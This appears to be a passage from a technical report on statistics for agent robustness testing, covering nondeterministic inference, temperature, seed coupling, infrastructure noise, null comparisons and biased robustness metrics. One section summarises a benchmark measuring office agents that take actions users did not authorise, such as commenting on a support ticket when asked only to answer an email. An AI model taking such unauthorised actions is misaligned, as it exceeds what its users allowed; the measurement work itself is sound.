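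The first two models in the table write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives rounding more chances to change the output. Their two most probable tokens are also often nearly tied. At one such point, "know" was 6 percentage points more probable than "have" in one answer and 0.01 points less probable in another. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged at some point between configurations on over 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

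### Deterministic serving and its price

Thinking Machines removed the dependence on batch size by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU. The new kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums, add the numbers in the same order for every batch size. In attention, for example, ordinary software might split 1,000 stored entries into four pieces of 250 so that four cores can work at once, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The rewritten kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so the same entries always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

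The kernels slowed inference. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though this was an improvement on the first version's 55. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising the kernels, so later versions may be faster. It published them as a library, with an example for vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models. An evaluator who runs such a model can install them, but one who calls a hosted model gets whatever the provider runs. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, since another GPU or another version of the PyTorch library may round differently. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also lists driver versions as a source of variation and notes that engineers can remove many of these sources, though doing so has drawbacks.

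Calculating in FP32 makes divergence rare even though the order of additions can still vary, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

Deterministic serving may be a poor use of computing time for estimating an average gap. If it takes 1.6 times as long, the same time on an ordinary server would allow 1.6 times as many runs, which would cut the variance from run noise by 38%. Deterministic serving is worthwhile only if its other benefits outweigh that reduction.

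### Temperature zero can change the agent

Bjarnason and colleagues tested six pairings of model and scaffold and found that using temperature zero instead of the recommended temperature did not reduce noise in any of them.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | Standard deviation at recommended temperature (points) | At temperature zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
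| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Averaged over the six pairings, the variance was about 1.5 times as high at temperature zero. Chance could explain an increase of that size, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about a fifth. The noise appeared with Devstral-2, which the team reached through a hosted service, and also with the other two models, which it ran on its own vLLM servers, so running one's own server is not enough to remove it.

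Setting the temperature to zero mainly delayed the point where two runs diverged. The median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56 for DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, and from 9 to 32 for Qwen3-32B. Even the later positions are very early in a coding task.

The setting lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. With ten runs in each condition, both drops are more than 20 standard errors. Qwen3-32B lost 1.6 points in R2E-Gym, a little over two standard errors, and Devstral-2 gained half a point or less in each scaffold, well within noise. This pattern is plausible because Devstral-2's recommended temperature is already close to zero and DeepSWE-preview's is the furthest from it, but three models are too few to establish a rule. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview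 solve problems.

A robustness test at temperature zero would therefore test DeepSWE-preview in a weaker configuration than the recommended one. Suppose a fault ruins one in five runs that would otherwise have succeeded. In nano-agent, the fault would lower the success rate by 6.3 points at the recommended temperature and 4.1 points at zero, so the agent would look more robust at zero because it had fewer successes to lose. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave in use should test it at the temperature it will run at.

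### A repeatable run is still one draw

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether office agents take actions the user did not authorise, such as commenting on a support ticket when asked only to answer an email. Eleven models each ran 201 tasks once at temperature zero, and the appendix describes the resulting rates as "exact on the fixed corpus."

This is right as a count of what happened in the recorded runs. The scorer is a fixed program that replays each agent's successful changes on a copy of the starting data, so anyone with the recordings would get the same rates. A rerun would reliably reproduce those rates only if every model ran on batch-invariant software that never changed. The eleven models include versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, for which the evaluator controls neither the software nor the load. If their noise at temperature zero resembles ordinary run noise, then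 by Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two models with violation rates near 12% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A rerun could easily reorder the four models with rates between 11.9% and 13.4%.

The paper's larger contrasts are more reliable than it suggests when it warns that its confidence intervals reflect the choice of task templates and not variation between repeated runs. Each template's result comes from single runs and so already contains run noise, which a bootstrap over templates captures along with the other differences between templates. The interval of 8.9 to 24.8 points for the 16.4-point difference between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 can therefore stand.

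Suppose, though, that every run were deterministic. The booking agent from the earlier example succeeds with probability 0.7, meaning on 70% of possible seeds. With one fixed seed, it would either always succeed or always fail at a given task, so five runs would give the same result five times. The gap over 25 tasks would also be the same each time, including any part of it that was due to chance. If a harmless perturbation happened to produce a 12-point drop, the drop would recur in every rerun, and the evaluator could mistake the repetition for evidence of a real effect.

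A fixed seed is useful for reproducing a bug or checking someone else's result, but estimating an average takes many seeds. Yuan and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, the standard deviation across configurations was 9.2 points for a single BF16 run at temperature zero, 1.7 for an average of 16 sampled runs, and 0.4 for an average of 64. A single FP32 run at temperature zero did not vary at all, but it gave only one result per problem, which need not be typical of the model.

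One recommendation is to sample several times and report the mean with error bars if the budget allows, and to use FP32 for a single run at temperature zero. Repeated sampling suits a robustness test better, because the gap being measured is a difference between two averages. The evaluator should choose the seeds beforehand and report the results for all of them, to avoid selecting a flattering one afterwards.

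### Sharing random draws between conditions

Using the same seeds for the clean and perturbed runs can also make a comparison more precise. Statisticians call this coupling. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies it to comparisons between language models.

It works through the way the sampler chooses a token. In the Gumbel-max method, the model first assigns each possible token t a probability p_t. The sampler then draws a random number u_t between 0 and 1 for every token, converts it to g_t = −ln(−ln u_t), and picks the token with the largest value of

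ln p_t + g_t

The formula selects each token with exactly its probability under the model. It also separates the model's part of the choice (p_t) from the random part (g_t), so an evaluator can hold g_t fixed and change p_t.

Suppose the booking agent chooses between a morning flight and an afternoon flight, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 in the clean condition and 0.6 and 0.4 in the perturbed one. With separate random numbers, the two runs make the same choice 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). With shared numbers, they make the same choice 90% of the time and differ only in the 10% of cases where the shift in probability changes the choice. Sharing the numbers doesn't change the choice probabilities in either condition, so the average gap stays the same.

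What changes is the variance of the difference, which falls by twice the covariance between the clean and perturbed results. With separate draws on a given task, the covariance is zero. Take a task with success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Its variance with one run per condition is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. If coupling were perfect, so that every draw that succeeded under perturbation also succeeded clean, the covariance would be 0.18 and the variance would fall to 0.09, and a fifth of the runs would give the same precision. A perturbation with no effect would then show a gap of exactly zero. (This covariance comes from shared luck within a task. Pairing by task removes shared difficulty, and the two savings add up.)

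Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that coupling needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, using models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. If the two sides are equally noisy, a 75% saving corresponds to a correlation of 0.75 between their results. The method requires no extra computation, because PyTorch's default sampler already works this way and the evaluator only has to reuse the seed. The models must share a vocabulary, which is always true when one agent is tested in two conditions. The proofs that coupling helps cover single-token answers, and one of them requires the two models to be similar enough, so the team expects the largest benefit when comparing close variants of one model. A robustness test uses the same model on both sides, so it seems at first to be an ideal case.

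The guarantee covers only average scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that when judges choose the better of two responses, coupling can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited samples. Coupling may therefore also change the result when a judge directly compares clean trajectories with perturbed ones.

### Why coupling may fade in an agent's run

Their experiments score single responses, while an agent acts over many steps. If the flight-search tool times out, the perturbed run uses its second model call to retry the search, while the clean run uses its second call to read fares. From then on, the same random numbers affect different decisions. Numbering the draws by step doesn't fix this, because the two runs' steps no longer correspond. A paraphrased instruction makes the problem worse because it changes the model's input before the first token.

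When a fault occurs in the middle of a run, shared draws mostly preserve what the two runs had in common before the fault. Suppose that by its first tool call the booking agent has chosen one of two plans, each in half of the runs, and that the plans succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, as before. If the two runs share the plan but nothing afterwards, the covariance between their outcomes is the variance between plans, which is 0.04. With a harmless fault, the variance of the difference in outcomes is then 0.34 instead of the 0.42 for independent runs, a reduction of 19%.

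Thinking Machines measured a slowdown from 26 to 42 seconds with deterministic serving. When both conditions are equally noisy, coupling multiplies the variance by one minus the correlation, so deterministic serving at that speed saves time for the same precision only if the correlation exceeds 0.38. The correlation in this example is 0.19, so the slowdown would outweigh the saving. (Time spent waiting for tools, which the kernels do not affect, would lower the threshold.) Shared seeds do not slow an ordinary server, but rounding can separate the runs before the fault arrives. Bjarnason and colleagues saw most pairs of runs of DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B split within the first hundred tokens, even with identical inputs at temperature zero.

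An evaluator can also give both conditions the same early steps without using seeds. The agent runs up to the tool call where the fault would occur. The evaluator saves the conversation and the state of the environment, then continues the run from that point several times with the fault and several times without it. Both conditions therefore start with the same plan, and the evaluator runs the beginning only once. Continuations from one saved point count as repeats within a task, not as new tasks, because they share a beginning. The evaluator also needs a few different beginnings per task to represent the agent's usual range of plans. The method cannot help with changes that apply from the first message.

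### Fixing the tools, the state and the faults

Other sources of randomness lie outside the model. A test can record what each tool returned and give the same answer whenever an agent repeats the call. This suits read-only tools such as a flight search. But an agent that tries a different approach will make calls that nobody recorded, and a recording won't reflect changes the agent makes, such as an updated reservation. For those cases the test needs a simulated environment that starts from the same snapshot each time and responds to the agent's actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives each model the same stored emails, calendar entries and tickets at the start of a task.

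Snapshots also protect against slow changes, or drift. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete on a command line, depends on outside software that its designers do not control. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, some of them caused by changes to this software after release. The corrected version raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged. Not all of those points come from drift, since the defects also included overly strict instructions and faulty checks. However, Terminal-Bench (2026) lists drift among the causes of the largest improvements, along with mismatched computing resources and misspecified tasks.

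A robustness test depends on the difference between two scores, so a stable ranking offers little reassurance. If an evaluator compares new perturbed runs with a clean score published months earlier, any drift since then becomes part of the measured difference. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show what users have to redo. A change to the first number means that the agent's environment changed and everyone must rerun the tasks, a change to the second means that regrading old runs is enough, and a change to the third means that old results remain valid. By this rule, clean and perturbed runs should not be compared if their first version numbers differ.

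Randomly placed faults need similar treatment when a test compares agents. With the earlier fault rate of 0.2 per call and three calls per task, an agent meets at least one fault on about 12 of 25 tasks on average. If every agent gets its own random faults, the number of affected tasks differs between two agents with a standard deviation of 3.5, so one of them may have an easier test. Giving every agent the same fault schedule removes this difference as long as the agents make similar numbers of calls. One schedule isn't enough here either, because if it happens to spare the most important call in a task, it doesn't test how the agent would handle losing that call. The evaluator should therefore average over several schedules and give all agents the same set.

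### Infrastructure noise and interleaved runs

Computing resources can change a score as much as a perturbation does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reported that machine setup alone can produce larger score differences than those between leading models on public leaderboards. The experiment ran one model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, ranging from stopping a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory to setting no limit.

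*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest resource limit to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate hardly changed between the first two settings (p = 0.40), because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 percentage points between the second setting and no limit, and the total difference between the strictest limit and no limit was 6 points (p < 0.01). Some strategies began to work with more memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any solution.

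In a smaller experiment on SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten runs each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. If the within-task variance was 0.11, the median implied by Bjarnason and colleagues' results, that difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Scores rose steadily with memory, which suggests the effect is real, but the evidence is much weaker than for Terminal-Bench.

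These limits can also interact with a perturbation. An agent that recovers from a fault by retrying uses more time and memory than it would on the clean task, so a tight limit can turn a slow recovery into a failure. The test then overstates the agent's fragility if real users would wait for the answer. Anthropic's remedy is to guarantee each task its recommended resources but stop it only at a higher threshold, which was three times as high for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Terminal-Bench used the same approach to calibrate version 4.0, where every task has an eight-hour limit that leading models rarely or never reach.

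Both conditions need to run under the same limits, on the same kind of machine and at the same times. The surest way to do this is to interleave the runs. For each task, the evaluator runs the clean and perturbed versions close together and in random order, each in its own container so that they don't compete for memory. A busy server or an unannounced model update then affects both conditions about equally, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them.

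Adding more runs can't substitute for interleaving clean and perturbed runs. Suppose each day's server conditions shift every score by about 1 point, on a benchmark of 500 tasks with run noise of 1.5 points. With five interleaved runs per condition, the gap between clean and perturbed scores has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the evaluator does all five clean runs on one day and all five perturbed runs on another, the standard error is 1.7 points, and it would stay above 1.4 no matter how many runs were done each day. Spreading interleaved runs over several days also shows whether the gap depends on the day's conditions.

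## Apparent drops when the change has no effect

A *null comparison* applies a robustness test's analysis to two sets of clean runs. The evaluator labels one set "perturbed" and computes the gap between them. The true gap is zero, so any drop comes from chance or from the analysis itself. The standard-error formula predicts the size of chance gaps if its assumptions hold, and a null comparison checks that prediction. It also reveals calculations that produce a drop on average even when there is no real effect, which a standard error cannot do.

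### Clean runs against clean runs

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) contains six unintended null comparisons. Its system suggests diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, using four agents built on one language model. After the Diagnostician ranks candidate diseases, the Verifier checks the top candidate, the Interrogator proposes a follow-up examination, and the Narrator writes a summary. None of these last three agents can change the ranking. Chen removed each of them in turn, reran the system on 624 patients, and compared the share of patients whose correct disease came first.

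| Agent removed | Change with 10 candidates (points) | Change with 30 candidates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | −1.28 (p = 0.36) | −1.76 (p = 0.19) |
| Narrator | +2.40 (p = 0.063) | +0.80 (p = 0.58) |
| Interrogator | +0.80 (p = 0.52) | +0.16 (p = 1.00) |

The changes are nonzero because every rerun called the Diagnostician again at a temperature of 0.3. When Chen removed the Verifier from the 30-candidate version, the outcome changed for 57 patients, and the Diagnostician's scores differed for all 57. With 57 changed outcomes, the difference has a standard deviation of √57/624, or 1.2 points. Among six independent differences with this standard deviation, at least one would reach 2.4 points about a quarter of the time. Someone who saw only the largest entry might have concluded that the Narrator harms the ranking. Chen recommends first checking whether the removed part can affect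 the score, and reporting how much the unchanged system's score varies across reruns next to any such comparison.

None of the six differences was significant under McNemar's test, so an ordinary paired test was enough to prevent a false finding here. With single runs, bootstrap intervals over patients already include run-to-run variance, although Chen cautions that they leave it out.

Null comparisons are most useful when the assumptions behind the paired test fail. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls a simulated robot arm and samples its movements at random. They launched the same evaluation eleven times with identical code, on 324 episodes of a task in which the arm hits a block with a hammer. The highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points. About 40% of episodes change outcome between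 two runs. If the episodes vary independently, this implies a gap of about 8 points, and a gap of 14.5 would occur less than once in a hundred sets of eleven launches. Something therefore shifted whole launches up or down, although Sheng and colleagues found no trend over time and do not name a cause. A standard error computed from one launch would miss this shift, as would a null comparison that shuffled runs from a single launch. The two sets of clean runs have to be as separate in time and in the machines used as the clean and perturbed runs will be.

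One null comparison gives little information about the size of the noise. With 25 tasks and the median noise from SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two clean runs has a standard deviation of 9.5 points but is smaller than 3 points about a quarter of the time. Agreement across several comparisons is more reassuring. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), which tests robot models in simulated scenes with walking people, needed a second set of clean runs with different seeding. The two sets' success rates differed by at most 1.4 points for every combination of model and dataset.

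The apparatus that delivers a perturbation can itself affect the agent. For example, a program that sits between the agent and its tools to inject faults may slow every call. Running that program with the fault rate set to zero gives a placebo condition. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used a placebo to study warnings about tools that fail silently. One group of runs received a warning when a monitor was triggered, and the placebo group received the identical warning at other moments. Completion rates on 57 tasks were 7.0 points higher on one model and 5.3 on another with triggered warnings than with no warning, and 8.8 and 1.8 points higher with the placebo. None of these differences was significant, and there was no sign that the timing of the warnings mattered.

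### A noise floor in the wrong units

Some researchers measure the noise of the unchanged system once and reuse it as a threshold, or *noise floor*, for later results. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each of eight baseline settings three times and used the spread between runs to judge 15 modified versions, run once each. This assumes that the modifications leave the noise unchanged, so the study ran some other modified versions three times to check. The check can detect only large changes in noise, because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

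The noise floor also has to describe the same quantity as the effect. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three hosted models on 150 function-calling tasks. They ran the original requests ten times at temperature zero, and ran four harmless rewordings five times each. They measured variation from rewording as the spread of differences on single tasks, but variation from rerunning as the spread of differences in the overall score. From these figures they conclude that rewording produces 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. However, averaging over 150 tasks by itself shrinks a spread by a factor of about √150, or 12, when the tasks vary independently. An appendix gives the rerun spread for single tasks, which allows a like-for-like comparison.

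| Model | Rerun spread per task (points) | Rewording spread per task (points) | Like-for-like ratio | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 19 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 16 | 4.5 | 58 |

Rewording a request changed the larger Llama model's outcomes no more than sending the same request twice did, but it still had a substantial effect on the smaller model's outcomes. Using the same code for the null comparison and the real one would have prevented the mismatch, because both figures would have been in the same units.

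### Comparing whole sets of outputs

A success rate reduces every run to a pass or a fail. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead compares the outputs themselves, using the variation among clean outputs as the null distribution. The test has four steps.

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the perturbed prompt.
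2. Convert every answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Compute the similarity of each pair of clean answers, and of each clean answer with each perturbed one. With k = 10, this gives 45 similarities within the clean set and 100 between the sets.
3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This value is the effect size.
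4. Pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two sets of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. After B such shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled effect sizes at least as large as the real one)/(1 + B).

Shuffling the answers builds the null distribution, as in the permutation tests for success rates. The method shuffles answers rather than similarities because similarities that share an answer are correlated.

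In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a medical question and told them to act in various roles. For GPT-4, the four medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant, while "comedian" had an effect size of 0.32 (p < 0.001). An effect size of 0.2 is therefore ordinary when there is no detectable change, because two finite collections of similarities never match exactly. An effect size is hard to interpret without the average effect size from the shuffles for comparison.

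The test can also miss a real change because it doesn't use the similarities between perturbed runs. Suppose half of an agent's clean runs follow plan A and half follow plan B, and the perturbation makes every run follow plan B. Two clean runs share a plan half the time, and so do a clean run and a perturbed run. With many samples, the effect size approaches zero even though half of the runs changed plan. Two perturbed runs always share a plan, so adding those pairs to the comparison would reveal the change.

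### From answers to trajectories

To use the test on an agent, an evaluator needs a way to measure the distance between two trajectories. Embedding the whole text is risky because the result depends on the embedding model. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the role experiment with three other embedding models, all four medical roles became significant, although their effect sizes were at most 0.09. Long inputs also weakened the test. With prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, it detected none of the eight roles, and an agent's context is usually much longer than that.

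Comparing the structure of runs may work better. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a normalised edit distance, based on the number of changes needed to turn one run's structure into another's. It ran 20 tasks five times each in the clean condition, at temperature zero with fixed seeds. The median distance between two clean runs of the same task was 0 and the mean was 0.05. Bjarnason and colleagues saw the wording of runs diverge almost immediately, but runs with different wording can still take the same steps in the same order.

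The distance must ignore the perturbation itself. A perturbed trajectory that contains a timeout message differs from every clean trajectory by construction, so a measure that counted the message would give a significant result for any agent. The evaluator could remove the message, or compare only the agent's actions and the final state of the database.

Agent runs are expensive, so k will be small. With three runs per condition, there are only 20 ways to split the six trajectories, so the smallest possible p-value for a single task is 0.05. The evaluator can still test the benchmark as a whole by shuffling the condition labels within each task, averaging the effect sizes over tasks, and comparing the observed average with the averages from the shuffled data.

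A significant result would mean only that the agent behaves differently. If the booking agent retries after a timeout and then completes the booking, the perturbed trajectories contain an extra call but the success rate is unchanged. The perturbation could also change how often the agent chooses each of two equally good plans. The test could also miss a failure, because a reply that confirms a flight on 12 June is almost identical in meaning to one that confirms 21 June, but only one of them is correct. The test can help explain a gap in success or find changes in behaviour that the grader ignores, but the gap itself has to be measured from the success rates.

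### Statistical metamorphic testing

Software testers were comparing repeated outputs in this way before language models existed. They often test programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. In *metamorphic testing*, they change the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same value for 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π.

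A program with random output can fail such a check even when its code is correct. In 2007, Guderlei and Mayer replaced the check for equality with a statistical hypothesis test and called the method *statistical metamorphic testing*. According to *Testing randomized software by means of statistical hypothesis tests* (2007), earlier statistical tests of random software needed theoretical values for the distribution of its outputs. Comparing two samples from the program removes this need.

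Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, describes the procedure for programs that search randomly for good solutions. The tester runs the program N times on a problem and N times on an altered version that should have the same answer, then tests whether the two sets of results have the same mean. Yoo's program chose which features to include in a software release within a budget, and the alteration was to list the features in a different order. To see whether the method could find faults, Yoo used small automatic edits to the code to create 96 potentially faulty versions. Ten of these behaved exactly like the original, so they served as null cases in which any alarm would be false. The method was effective against some classes of fault.

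A robustness test is a metamorphic test of an agent, because a harmless paraphrase or a brief timeout should not change the agent's probability of success. It has the same weakness as Yoo's procedure, which returns "pass" whenever it finds no difference. With a small N, any program is therefore likely to pass.

### Keeping only the tasks that passed

A null comparison can also show that an analysis produces an average drop from noise alone. Several perturbation benchmarks use at least one of three such calculations, each of which is easy to fix.

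Evaluators often keep only the tasks that the agent solved in the clean condition, because a perturbation cannot cause a failure on a task the agent already fails. This filter creates an apparent drop when the evaluator uses the same single clean run to select the tasks and to compute the clean score. Suppose 50 tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and another 50 have 0.5. On average, the agent solves 45 of the first group and 25 of the second in the clean run, so the evaluator keeps 70 tasks with a clean score of 100%. If the perturbation has no effect, the agent solves an average of 45 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5 = 53 of those 70 tasks in the perturbed run, and the score falls to about 76%.

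In general, the false drop equals the average within-task variance divided by the average success rate. In the example, this is 0.17/0.7, or 24 points. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the figures from Bjarnason and colleagues imply a false drop of about 10 points. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym is noisier and succeeds less often, so its false drop would be about 32 points.

Sheng and colleagues ran the same hammer episodes twice. Their robot model succeeded in 54% of them the first time, and 36.8% of those successes became failures on the second run. A robustness test that kept only the episodes that succeeded the first time would have shown a drop of 37 points without any perturbation.

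Failed episodes show the reverse effect, since some succeed on a rerun without any change. Sheng and colleagues studied a program that takes over when a robot stalls. With the program, the robot succeeded in 63.5% of the episodes it had failed on its own. But it also succeeded in 43.2% of them on a plain rerun, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. Over all episodes, the program raised success by 13.5 points. This figure needs no correction because gains and losses on a plain rerun cancel out when all episodes are included.

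Evaluators can remove this bias by using one set of clean runs to choose tasks and another to score them. In the example, both the fresh clean runs and the perturbed runs would average 76%, so the gap would be zero. A stricter filter reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that passed all three of three clean runs, the score still drops from 100% to 84% under a harmless perturbation. Using all the tasks also removes the bias, but tasks that the agent never solves then shrink the gap.

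### Taking the worst of several variants

Some tests give the agent several variants of a task, such as ten paraphrases, and count the task as robust only if the agent solves all of them. If the agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each variant, it solves all ten 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Ten runs of the original wording would also all succeed only 35% of the time, so the apparent 55-point drop from a clean success rate of 90% comes from requiring ten successes rather than from the paraphrasing.

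The fair comparison is therefore with pass^10 in the clean condition. With this comparison, the worst-case score still reflects real weaknesses. Suppose an agent always solves the task under nine of the variants and never under the tenth. Its average is still 90%, but it never passes all ten, whereas at the same average it would pass ten clean runs 35% of the time. If there are too few clean runs to estimate pass^10, the evaluator can report the average over the variants, which has no such bias.

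Reporting the lowest benchmark score among the variants causes a milder form of the same problem. If ten harmless variants each get one run, the lowest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their true mean. This is 2.3 points on 500 tasks, where the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, and about 10 points on 25 tasks, where it is 6.7 points. The evaluator can remove this bias from the reported score by identifying the worst variant from one set of runs and then measuring it with fresh runs.

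### Capping the ratio at 1

Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio of perturbed to clean accuracy at 1. As the 25-task example showed, the cap biases the ratio downward, and the bias grows with the ratio's noise. Suppose the perturbation has no effect and the uncapped ratio is roughly normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of s. Half the time the ratio is above 1, and the cap lowers it to 1. The rest of the time it is below 1 by an average of 0.8s, so the capped ratio averages 1 − 0.4s.

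In the 25-task example, s is about 0.19 (0.13/0.7), which gives the average of 0.93 mentioned earlier. Running each task five times per condition raises that average to 0.97. Averaging capped ratios over many agents or perturbations does not reduce the bias, because the cap can only lower each ratio. The cap also lowers the scores of noisy agents more than those of steady ones, so it can make two equally robust agents look different.

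Leaving the ratio uncapped solves most of the problem. A small upward bias remains because chance variation in the denominator raises the average of a ratio. This bias is about 2% in the 25-task example, and adding up the successes of all runs before dividing reduces it. The plain difference in success rates has neither bias.

### Are perturbations interchangeable noise?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, compare robustness scores with the scores expected by chance. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, in 24 configurations that combined paraphrases, different numbers of worked examples, random characters and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

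Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a random baseline, which is the probability of 24 consistent answers if the model's chance of success on every question equaled its overall accuracy. On IMDB, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were 95 to 97% accurate. The baseline was between 33 and 54%, while the measured robustness was between 81 and 94%. The researchers conclude that chance does not explain the models' robustness and that it comes mainly from mastery of the task.

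This baseline is too easy to beat because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose a model always answers 94 of the 100 questions correctly and guesses on the other six. Its accuracy is 97%, so the baseline is 48%, but the model will give 24 consistent answers on about 94% of the questions even if the prompt never changes. Beating the baseline shows that questions differ in difficulty. A better null would be 24 runs of one unchanged configuration. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each configuration once, at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6, so they cannot tell how many of the inconsistent answers would have appeared without the changes.

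They also tested whether each kind of change affected average accuracy. About 70% of the tests were not significant, and no kind of change explained more than 0.5% of the variance in correctness. They suggest that different perturbations are largely equivalent ways of adding noise. The data for paraphrases and temperature fit that description, since neither had a significant effect on any dataset. The random characters, however, had a significant effect on four of the six datasets. Their effect on RewardBench, which tests judgments of other models' answers, was the largest in the study, at 0.5% of the variance. This share is small because most of the variance in correctness comes from the difficulty of the questions, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points in accuracy between versions of the prompt, as large as many of the gaps that robustness tests are meant to measure.

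Average accuracy can also stay the same while a perturbation changes which tasks the model gets right. In the function-calling tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 71 and 73% under all four rewordings, but its results on individual tasks varied 4.5 times as much between rewordings as between reruns.

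## Perturbation benchmarks with one or two runs per condition

Published benchmark results seldom include standard errors. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers benchmarks of every kind, not only robustness tests, and the figure is approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. A paper counts toward the 16% even if it tested only some of its results. AgentPerturb would count because it bootstraps its correlations, although its main table of performance drops has no error bars.

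Readers can often estimate rough error bars from the scores, the number of runs and a noise value measured elsewhere. For AgentPerturb and ReliabilityBench, these estimates confirm some of the headline results and overturn others.

### AgentPerturb and its 25 clean runs

Xu and colleagues perturb four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Each can be incomplete, contain irrelevant additions, or be wrong, which gives the twelve families of perturbation. One language model writes each altered version, and a second checks that the task is still solvable.

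The tasks come from Toolathlon and from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and law. Averaged over ten models, scores fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents (from a clean score of 70.3 to 55.0) and by 26.4% on Toolathlon (from 25.0 to 18.4).

Each model had 300 perturbed runs per benchmark but only 25 clean ones. With a within-task variance of 0.11, the median on SWE-bench Verified, a model's average drop has a run-noise variance of 0.11/25 + 0.11/300, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points. The 25 clean runs contribute 92% of that variance. If a model passes one clean task by luck, its clean score rises by 4 points, and so does its apparent drop under each of the twelve perturbations. Two more clean runs of each task would have reduced the standard error to 4.3 points.

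The table applies these figures to claims in the paper. For Toolathlon, it uses a within-task variance of 0.07 from repeated runs of that benchmark.

| Claim | Difference (points) | Standard error from run noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models drop on average, APEX-Agents | 15.3 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Ten models drop on average, Toolathlon | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash drops from 88.0 to 47.0, APEX-Agents | 41.0 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
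| Kimi-K3 drops from 40.0 to 39.0, APEX-Agents | 1.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
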